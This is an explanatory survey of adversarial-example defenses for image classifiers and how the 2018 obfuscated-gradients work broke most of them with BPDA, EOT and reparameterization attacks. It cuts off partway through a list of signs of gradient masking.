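# Teaching Adaptive Evaluation of Adversarial Defenses after the 2018 Obfuscated-Gradients Paper

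## Adversarial examples and what a failed attack shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In a well-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda leads an image classifier to label it a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow (2017), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, traces the problem to work on fooling spam filters in 2004 and dates its arrival in neural networks to 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which are models, training methods or added components meant to keep predictions correct on such inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most of these proposals rested on faulty or incomplete tests. In the best-known demonstration, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed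 in 2018 that seven of nine defenses accepted at one leading conference only appeared to resist attack, because they hid the gradients that standard attacks follow. The remedy is adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defense with attacks designed for it by someone who knows how it works.

### Definition and threat model

The term has no single accepted definition. Goodfellow (2018), who coined it, prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Work on defenses mostly uses a narrower version that a computer can check. Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a measure $D$ of the distance between two inputs. A changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if

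$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For images, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ distance). Other common choices are the Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) and the number of altered pixels ($\ell_0$). A small budget is meant to ensure that the true class stays the same, so that a new prediction must be an error. A small budget does not suit every domain, however. For example, an attacker who writes malware doesn't need to keep the file similar to the original, as long as it still does its damage and gets past the filter.

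The distance and the budget are part of the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send the model inputs and observe its outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

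### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most attacks follow a gradient. A model's loss is a number that grows as its prediction gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input indicates, pixel by pixel, which way to push in order to make it grow. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. There it computes the gradient and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any pixel that has now strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit, which is the "projection". The cycle then repeats from the new point:

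$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\Pi$ is the projection. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. To see how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images. The final losses were close together, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

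Their defense, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training procedure. It looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images PGD returns. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, the resulting network correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues thought this far from satisfactory, but the method later withstood attacks when other defenses did not. In *Class 3*, a student write-up of a University of Virginia seminar from early 2018, Team Gibbon singled it out as the approach that did not rely on hidden gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial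 Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can make any change within a set budget. Its true value is usually infeasible to compute. A few hundred randomly drawn inputs are enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change to each input, which random sampling may never find. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed it. The measured robust accuracy includes the inputs where the attack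 missed one, so it is an upper bound on the true value.

The results that Mądry and colleagues published for their CIFAR-10 network show how far this bound can move while the network stays the same.

| Attack on the same network ($\epsilon$ = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
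| Fast gradient sign method, full access | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, full access | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, full access | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the attack in the top row would conclude that the network was almost immune. Sometimes simple reasoning can expose a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can recognize.

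Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, made the same point in terms of failures. A test that finds $n$ bad inputs shows that there are at least $n$, whereas security requires knowing that there are at most $n$. They cited Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. The same essay recommends CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, on the ground that high accuracy against its attacks would show conclusively that a defense is strong. That does not follow, because a reference implementation guards against programming mistakes in the attack but does not ensure that the attack is the right one for the defense.

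A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, which a failed attack cannot, and Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. But as of 2019, the best defenses without proofs had estimated robustness orders of magnitude beyond what proofs could certify. The proofs also covered only specific inputs, with no guarantee for new ones. Most evaluations therefore had to rely on attacks.

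### Gradient masking before 2018

A defense can stop a gradient-following attack by making the gradient useless, without removing any adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this effect gradient masking. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explained it with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* An image classifier might report 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. Tiny changes to the image move these numbers a little, and the attacker can use those movements to choose a direction. Suppose the owner now restricts the output to the label "airplane". Tiny changes no longer alter the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to move in. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats as it did before.

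Attackers can also work around the missing gradient by sending inputs to the defended model, recording the labels it returns, and training a substitute model on those inputs and labels. Adversarial examples computed on the substitute often fool the original too, a property known as transferability. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes a network trained on fast-gradient-sign examples with a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, the network misclassified 10.12% of examples computed directly on it and 38.54% of examples computed on a substitute. An attacker with less information should not do better than one with more, so when this happens, the direct attack is probably failing for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

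*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training against a single-step attack can mask gradients unintentionally. The training loss falls if the network becomes robust, but it also falls if the loss surface becomes so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step no longer produces an effective attack. One large image classifier trained this way misclassified 36.3% of test images when the adversarial examples were computed on a different, undefended network, but 26.6% when they were computed on the classifier itself. Training against a stronger attack, such as PGD, is one way to avoid this problem, but it requires considerable computation.

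All this was public knowledge a year before the 2018 paper. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) listed gradient masking as a failed type of defense and said that all the defenses tested by then had failed because they were not adaptive. Each blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defense.

### The break of defensive distillation

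In 2016 defensive distillation was one of the two defenses with the best reported results, adversarial training being the other. It works on the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a "temperature" $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on these softer labels at the same temperature, but runs it at temperature 1 when it is in use. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues, who invented this defense, reported that it reduced attack success from about 95% to 0.5%.

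*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined why the attacks failed. Training divided the scores by 100, so the network learned to make them about 100 times larger. A longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), explains that at temperature 1, scores of that size give probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing the scores by $T$ again before computing the gradient fixed this. With this and two other small changes, an existing attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits, up from 0.45%. The modified attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the changes to distilled networks, but it gives no sign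 that distillation helped.

Within days, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) replied in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also withstood the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner tried their division trick on that attack, found that distillation still held, and said they could not explain why. However, the three new attacks in their longer paper succeeded on every image, so resistance to one more existing attack was little evidence of robustness. Fast-gradient-sign examples computed on a substitute model also evaded the defense. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the original method.

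### The break of ten detectors

Some researchers then tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained parameters. Six of the ten did significantly worse than believed against a strong attack, even when the attacker was unaware of the detector. One detector, a second network that took the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

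Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The difference came from faint traces that attacks leave on the blank borders of MNIST images, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. The attacker usually merged classifier and detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial", then attacked that function like any other classifier. This did not work against one detector, which switched off random parts of the network, ran each image many times, and flagged it if the predictions disagreed. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the detector would have seemed partly robust against an attacker with full knowledge. But they found that the disagreement score made the merged function very hard to optimize,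 so they instead searched for images that received the attacker's label from several randomly thinned networks at once. This succeeded 98% of the time, although the necessary changes on CIFAR-10, while still invisible, were about five times larger than without the detector. So even an attack designed for a specific defense can fail because the attack itself is poor.

### What a defense may keep secret

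Kerckhoffs' principle, named after an author who wrote in 1883, holds that a system should be secure even if the adversary knows how it works. Security engineers have long used it to answer the objection that real attackers do not know the defense. Carlini and colleagues apply it to adversarial examples even where the attacker has only black-box access, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in the detector study only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they later regretted not saying so explicitly.

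The principle allows some secrets, such as the key in an encryption system whose algorithm is public. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret acceptable if the owner can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A defense method fails the first condition, because replacing it means inventing another defense. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are acceptable, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the owner adds to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

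## How the 2018 paper broke defenses that hid their gradients

In January 2018, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) announced its accepted papers, several of which proposed defenses against adversarial examples. Three days later, according to WIRED, a first-year MIT graduate student named Anish Athalye posted a web page saying that seven of these defenses were broken, including work from Google, Amazon and Stanford. He had worked with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) initially reported that seven of eight defenses depended on hidden gradients, and in the final version seven of nine. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

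Gradient masking can be an accident of training, as in networks trained against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that the design of a defense necessarily causes, whether or not its builders intend it.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Software computes a network's gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers and computes the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's derivative. If even one layer lacks a usable derivative, the resulting gradient is useless.

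A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong. The usual cause is an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Numerical instability can also cause it, as can an operation that is differentiable in theory but whose gradient does not lead to a higher loss overall.

A *stochastic* gradient comes from a defense that randomly alters the image or the network each time it runs. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model under one random draw, but the next draw will be different.

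*Vanishing* and *exploding* gradients appear when a defense runs a long loop before classifying an image, such as hundreds of small steps that clean it up. The backward pass then multiplies at least one factor for every step. The product of 200 factors is less than a billionth if each is 0.9, and about 190 million if each is 1.1. At such extremes, the computed gradient no longer gives a reliable direction.

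### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Many defenses put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so that the defended model is $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor should clean the image without changing what it shows, which means that $g(x) \approx x$. If it rounds or compresses, it has no useful derivative of its own. But a function that returns nearly the same thing it received behaves, on a coarse scale, like the identity function, and the derivative of the identity is 1. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) puts that derivative in place of the missing one:

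$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the real defense on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image $g(\hat{x})$, and uses that gradient to update $\hat{x}$.

Suppose that a defense takes a single number in place of an image and rounds it to the nearest 0.1. The classifier behind it gives class B the score $f(u) = 1/(1+e^{-20(u-0.45)})$, which passes one half at 0.45, so it assigns class A below 0.45 and class B above. The input $x = 0.43$ rounds to 0.4, where the score is 0.27, so the label is A. Every input between 0.35 and 0.45 also rounds to 0.4, so small changes to $x$ don't change the score. The true gradient is therefore $f'(0.4) \times 0 = 0$, and PGD would stay where it started.

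With BPDA, the attacker treats the derivative of rounding as 1. The gradient becomes $f'(0.4) \times 1 \approx 3.9$, which is positive, so the attacker should increase $x$. A step of 0.03 raises $x$ to 0.46, which the defense rounds to 0.5. The score rises to 0.73 and the label flips to B. In this example, the rounding removed the gradient but gave no protection, because inputs below 0.45 get label A and inputs above 0.45 get label B with or without it.

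The method also works for a layer deeper in the network that does not resemble the identity. The attacker finds a differentiable function close to that layer and uses it only in the backward pass. The forward pass has to keep the real defense, or the attacker would be attacking a different model. Suppose the threshold in the example were 0.42 and the input 0.41. An attacker who left out the rounding would push the input to 0.43 and count that as a success, but the real defense rounds 0.43 down to 0.4 and keeps the old label. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement in both passes failed completely against one of the ICLR defenses and was many times less effective against another. Each step of BPDA is slightly off, so the attack often needs more steps.

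### Expectation over Transformation and reparameterization

Against a randomized defense, the attacker averages. Let $t$ be a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$ that the attacker knows. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had published with other coauthors in 2017, raises the expected loss over all draws instead of the loss under one of them. Writing $f$ here for whatever quantity the attacker wants to push up or down, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample of $k$ draws approximates it:

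$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is +1, but each random draw adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A single draw then gives +4 or −2, so its sign is wrong half the time. The average of 10 draws has the wrong sign about 17% of the time, and the average of 30 draws about 2% of the time. The attacker needs to know how the defense chooses its random numbers, but not which ones it will use.

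For defenses that run a long loop $g$ before classifying, Athalye and colleagues proposed reparameterization, a change of variable. Such a loop often looks for the nearest image of an approved kind, such as the images that a generative model can produce. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ that produces only images of that kind, and writes the adversarial example as $x = h(z)$. The loop then has nothing to correct:

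$$g(h(z)) = h(z), \quad \text{so} \quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).$$

The attacker can now search over $z$, and the backward pass goes through $h$ once instead of through every step of the loop.

### The design of the case study

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues took all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They tested each defense under the threat model its inventors had chosen, with the same measure of distance and on a dataset for which the inventors claimed robustness. This was the important design choice, because fooling a model by breaking its inventors' rules is often easy but would not show that their claims were wrong.

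The attacker in these tests had white-box access, but for randomized defenses knew only the distribution of the random values. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, because many classes, such as two breeds of dog, are so alike that confusing them would mean little. Most attacks ran until they stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

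In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues estimated that most of the defense papers devoted about half their space to evaluation. They also said they had reproduced the original claims against the weaker attacks first tried, and had shown their own results to the defenses' inventors.

| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Type of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
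| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Stochastic | 0% |
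| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | None found | 15% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.031 is nearly the same as the 8 out of 255 that Mądry and colleagues used. The $\ell_2$ budgets are averaged over the pixels. Rows with different datasets are hard to compare, because robustness is much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and much harder on ImageNet. For thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend, the inventors also proposed adding adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each defense alone.

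### Thermometer encoding

Jacob Buckman, Aurko Roy, Colin Raffel and Ian Goodfellow designed thermometer encoding around a theory of why adversarial examples exist. On this theory, neural networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes that all push in the same direction add up to a large change in the output. The defense breaks the linearity by replacing each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ zeros and ones, which fills up like the column of a thermometer:

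$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves this encoding the same, so ordinary gradient attacks have no gradient to follow. Buckman and his coauthors therefore wrote Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent, an attack that searches over the encoded values. A network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against this attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031. When they also trained the network on examples from the attack, accuracy rose to 80%, far above what Mądry and colleagues had reached with adversarial training alone.

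Their own paper already contained a sign of a problem. Adversarial examples computed on a different model, an ordinary adversarially trained network, cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, which was lower than attacks with full access to the defended network had achieved.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with ramps:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

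For a pixel at 0.66, the ten entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up recovers the real encoding, 1111110000. (The published formula rounds down, which must be a mistake because it would make every entry zero.) The ramp has a derivative of 1 at every level the pixel has passed, so gradients can reach the pixel again in the backward pass. The forward pass still uses the real encoding.

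Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and to 0% at the full budget, no better than a network without any defense. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% against the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Another version of their paper gives 20%, but both figures are well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. They argue that adversarial training only prepares a network for attacks about as strong as the one it trains on. The encoding had weakened the training attack, which made adversarial training less effective.

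### Input transformations and random resizing

Chuan Guo and three coauthors tried to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it. As baselines they used cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of color levels, and JPEG compression. They added two transformations of their own. Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches taken from clean images. The best of these defenses kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried. Their white-box attacks failed, and they attributed much of this to randomness that the attacker could not see.

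Athalye and colleagues broke each transformation separately. They used only EOT against cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function against color reduction and JPEG compression. They combined the two techniques against total variance minimization and quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. At the smallest budget Guo and his coauthors had considered, the attack produced the chosen wrong label every time, and accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and colleagues accepted that they had usually attacked the parts of a defense one at a time, although a defender could stack several transformations. They pointed to earlier work in which combinations of weak defenses were seldom much stronger than their strongest member.

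Guo and his coauthors said the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. That may well be true, but the case study did not test it, and Guo's paper had claimed robustness against white-box attackers.

Cihang Xie and his coauthors relied on randomness alone. Their defense enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. They tested the defense against attacks designed for the undefended classifier, for one fixed combination, and for a small fixed set of combinations. The strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images the classifier had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible and doubted that it would converge.

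EOT draws a few new combinations at every step instead of having to cover them all, so the adversarial example can't specialize in any particular set. The earlier attack produced examples that worked for the combinations used to create them but not for others. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defended classifier was wrong in all ten random draws, so lucky draws do not explain the result.

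### Activation pruning and the mistake in its attack

Stochastic activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network. In each layer, the defense draws $r$ neurons at random with replacement, favoring those with large outputs $h_j$, and sets all the others to zero. The chance that neuron $j$ survives is

$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r, \qquad p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},$$

and the defense divides each surviving output by $q_j$ to make up for the losses. Guneet Dhillon and his coauthors had tested it only with an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and added up the gradients of ten random draws at each one. They reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

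This result rested on an error, because Carlini had attacked a much weaker defense than the published one. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explained that the published defense runs each image through the network many times and averages the outputs. Carlini had left this step out when he rebuilt the defense in 2018. Without the averaging, pruning hurt accuracy on ordinary images too much, so he compensated by setting $r$ to twice the layer's width instead of the width itself. By the formula above, a neuron with an activation of average size in a wide layer then survives about 86% of the time instead of 63%.

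The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version, producing the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images even after more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded on 70%, which suggested that the pruning was masking gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore tried BPDA in a new way, keeping the pruning in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. Accuracy dropped to 0.1%.

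The 2018 conclusion about this defense was correct, but for more than two years the published evidence for it came from an attack that does not work on the actual defense. One successful attack is enough to break a defense, but only if it targets a correct implementation. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because the code for both papers was public, and Carlini took sole responsibility for the error. They thought he should have been suspicious when the rebuilt network needed a different setting from the one in the original paper. They also warned against treating BPDA as a fix for every optimization problem, because it follows a gradient known to be wrong and careless use often weakens an attack.

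### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Yang Song and his coauthors based PixelDefend on the idea that a model of natural images would assign low probability to adversarial examples. The defense uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, to search pixel by pixel for a highly probable image within a small distance of the input. It then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. They measured 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They ruled out an attack through the whole system because the gradient would vanish over so many steps and the attack would require too much computation.

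BPDA avoids both obstacles by replacing the loop with the identity function in the backward pass. This is again a reasonable approximation because the cleaned image is close to the original. The attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues ran it on only 500 test images because they lacked computing power, but that is enough to distinguish 9% from 46%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

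Defense-GAN works on a similar idea but proved harder to break. Pouya Samangouei and his coauthors trained a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an input $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. The search runs many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points. Samangouei and his coauthors attacked the defense by differentiating through all these steps. Their attack had no limit on how much it could change the image, yet it fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7, so the low rate suggested that the attack was broken.

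Reparameterization seems made for this case. Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce, by minimizing

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where the first term keeps the image close to the original, $\ell$ is small when the classifier makes a mistake, and $c$ balances the two. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, they found an adversarial example for every image. The average change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense. If the defense always found the closest image in the generator's range, it would return these examples unchanged and misclassify all of them.

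Defense-GAN's search does not always find the exact image. It can stop at a nearby one, and this small error was often enough to lose the adversarial effect. Athalye and colleagues reported that the reparameterization attack does not succeed against Defense-GAN as built. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images and left the accuracy at 55%. Reparameterization therefore broke no defense in the study as originally built, and the results against both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN came from BPDA. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues named a full break of Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

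Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met the challenge in a revised version of 2019. They also searched among the generator's images, but they added EOT. At each step they nudged the image in random directions and looked for a $z$ whose image the classifier would still get wrong on average:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\Big(f\Big(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\lVert \tau \rVert}\Big),\, y\Big)\Big] \quad \text{with } G(z) \text{ within the budget around } x.$$

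Here $\tau$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the size of the nudge. The nudges presumably imitate errors in the defense's search, so that the example still works when the search misses it slightly. This attack reduced accuracy to 3% under the same budget and settings where the 2018 attack had left 55%, and to 5% with the settings recommended in the original Defense-GAN paper. The defense's inventors had reported 96%. The 55% in the table therefore reflected the limits of the 2018 attack and very little robustness.

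### The detector based on neighbor distances

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a measure of how the distances from a point to its neighbors are spread. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from an image $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbor, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

Three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4. Three neighbors at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19, because they are all nearly the same distance away. Xingjun Ma, Bo Li and their coauthors measured these distances inside the layers of a network. They found higher LID for adversarial examples from existing attacks than for ordinary images, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They also tried an adaptive attack meant to fool the network and lower the LID at the same time, but it never succeeded.

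Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to the detector's use of an image's nearest neighbors. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbors, but a successful adversarial example may need different ones. Instead of repairing that attack, they ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. The network's accuracy fell to 2% at a budget of 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of these examples as harmless, almost the same as the 98% it passed among unaltered images. A stronger attack was enough, even from someone who did not know that the detector was there, as with several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner had examined in 2017.

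Ma and his coauthors told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended the detector only as a way to study the properties of adversarial examples, never as a defense. Athalye and colleagues note this in their published paper, but they included the detector because Ma and his coauthors had presented the failure of their own adaptive attack as evidence that the method was hard to evade. The result also matters for the study of adversarial examples, since a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks and not a feature of adversarial examples in general.

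### Why two adversarially trained models kept their claims

Athalye and colleagues attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues and measured 47% accuracy, about the same as the 45.8% originally reported. They believed that this network does not hide its gradients, because gradient attacks sometimes work on it and because Mądry and colleagues had run all the checks for masked gradients that the 2018 paper recommends. Adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or long loop between the image and the loss, so BPDA and EOT had nothing to get around. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues listed this network as a challenge because they had not been able to break it at all.

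*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes two limitations of adversarial training. Other researchers had found it difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and a network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ adversarial examples gains limited robustness against attacks bounded in another distance.

The accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training, a defense by Taesik Na and his coauthors, held up when retested, though it was low. They first trained one network and computed adversarial examples on it with a many-step attack. They then trained a second network on these examples together with single-step ones, which take less computation, and pushed it to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copy. Because they had tested the result with a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, they claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%,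 while the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70% at the same budget. A claim that holds up shows that the original evaluation was sound, even if the defense is weak.

### How the inventors of the defenses responded

WIRED asked several researchers behind the defenses for comment in March 2018. Bo Li, a coauthor of the LID paper, agreed that the attack had exposed problems and said such feedback helps researchers make progress. Zachary Lipton, a coauthor of the activation pruning paper, had not studied the analysis closely but found it plausible that an attacker can evade every existing defense. Yang Song declined to comment because the analysis was under review at another conference, and Google declined to comment on its own paper. The magazine mentioned some academic dispute over details of the claims. Later publications document only one technical error, in the attack on activation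 pruning, and the corrected attack still broke the defense.

A few months later, Goodfellow, who had helped design thermometer encoding, wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that many defenses seem to withstand several adaptive attacks until someone breaks them, and that their success was usually an illusion, for example because of gradient masking. He still considered many of them useful because breaking them leads to stronger attacks. BPDA is one such attack, which Athalye and his coauthors developed to get past defenses like these. This benefit depends on someone breaking the defenses, which in this case three outsiders did after the conference had accepted the papers. Battista Biggio, a researcher at the University of Cagliari who was not involved, told WIRED that people in machine learning tend to trust each other, whereas security researchers are always suspicious, and that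 the field had no agreed method for evaluating security.

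## What the 2019 evaluation guideline asks for

Biggio was right that the field had no agreed method for evaluating security in early 2018, but the paper he was commenting on contained the beginnings of one. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients and not because the model is robust:

1. An attack that takes one gradient step succeeds more often than an attack that takes many.
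2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
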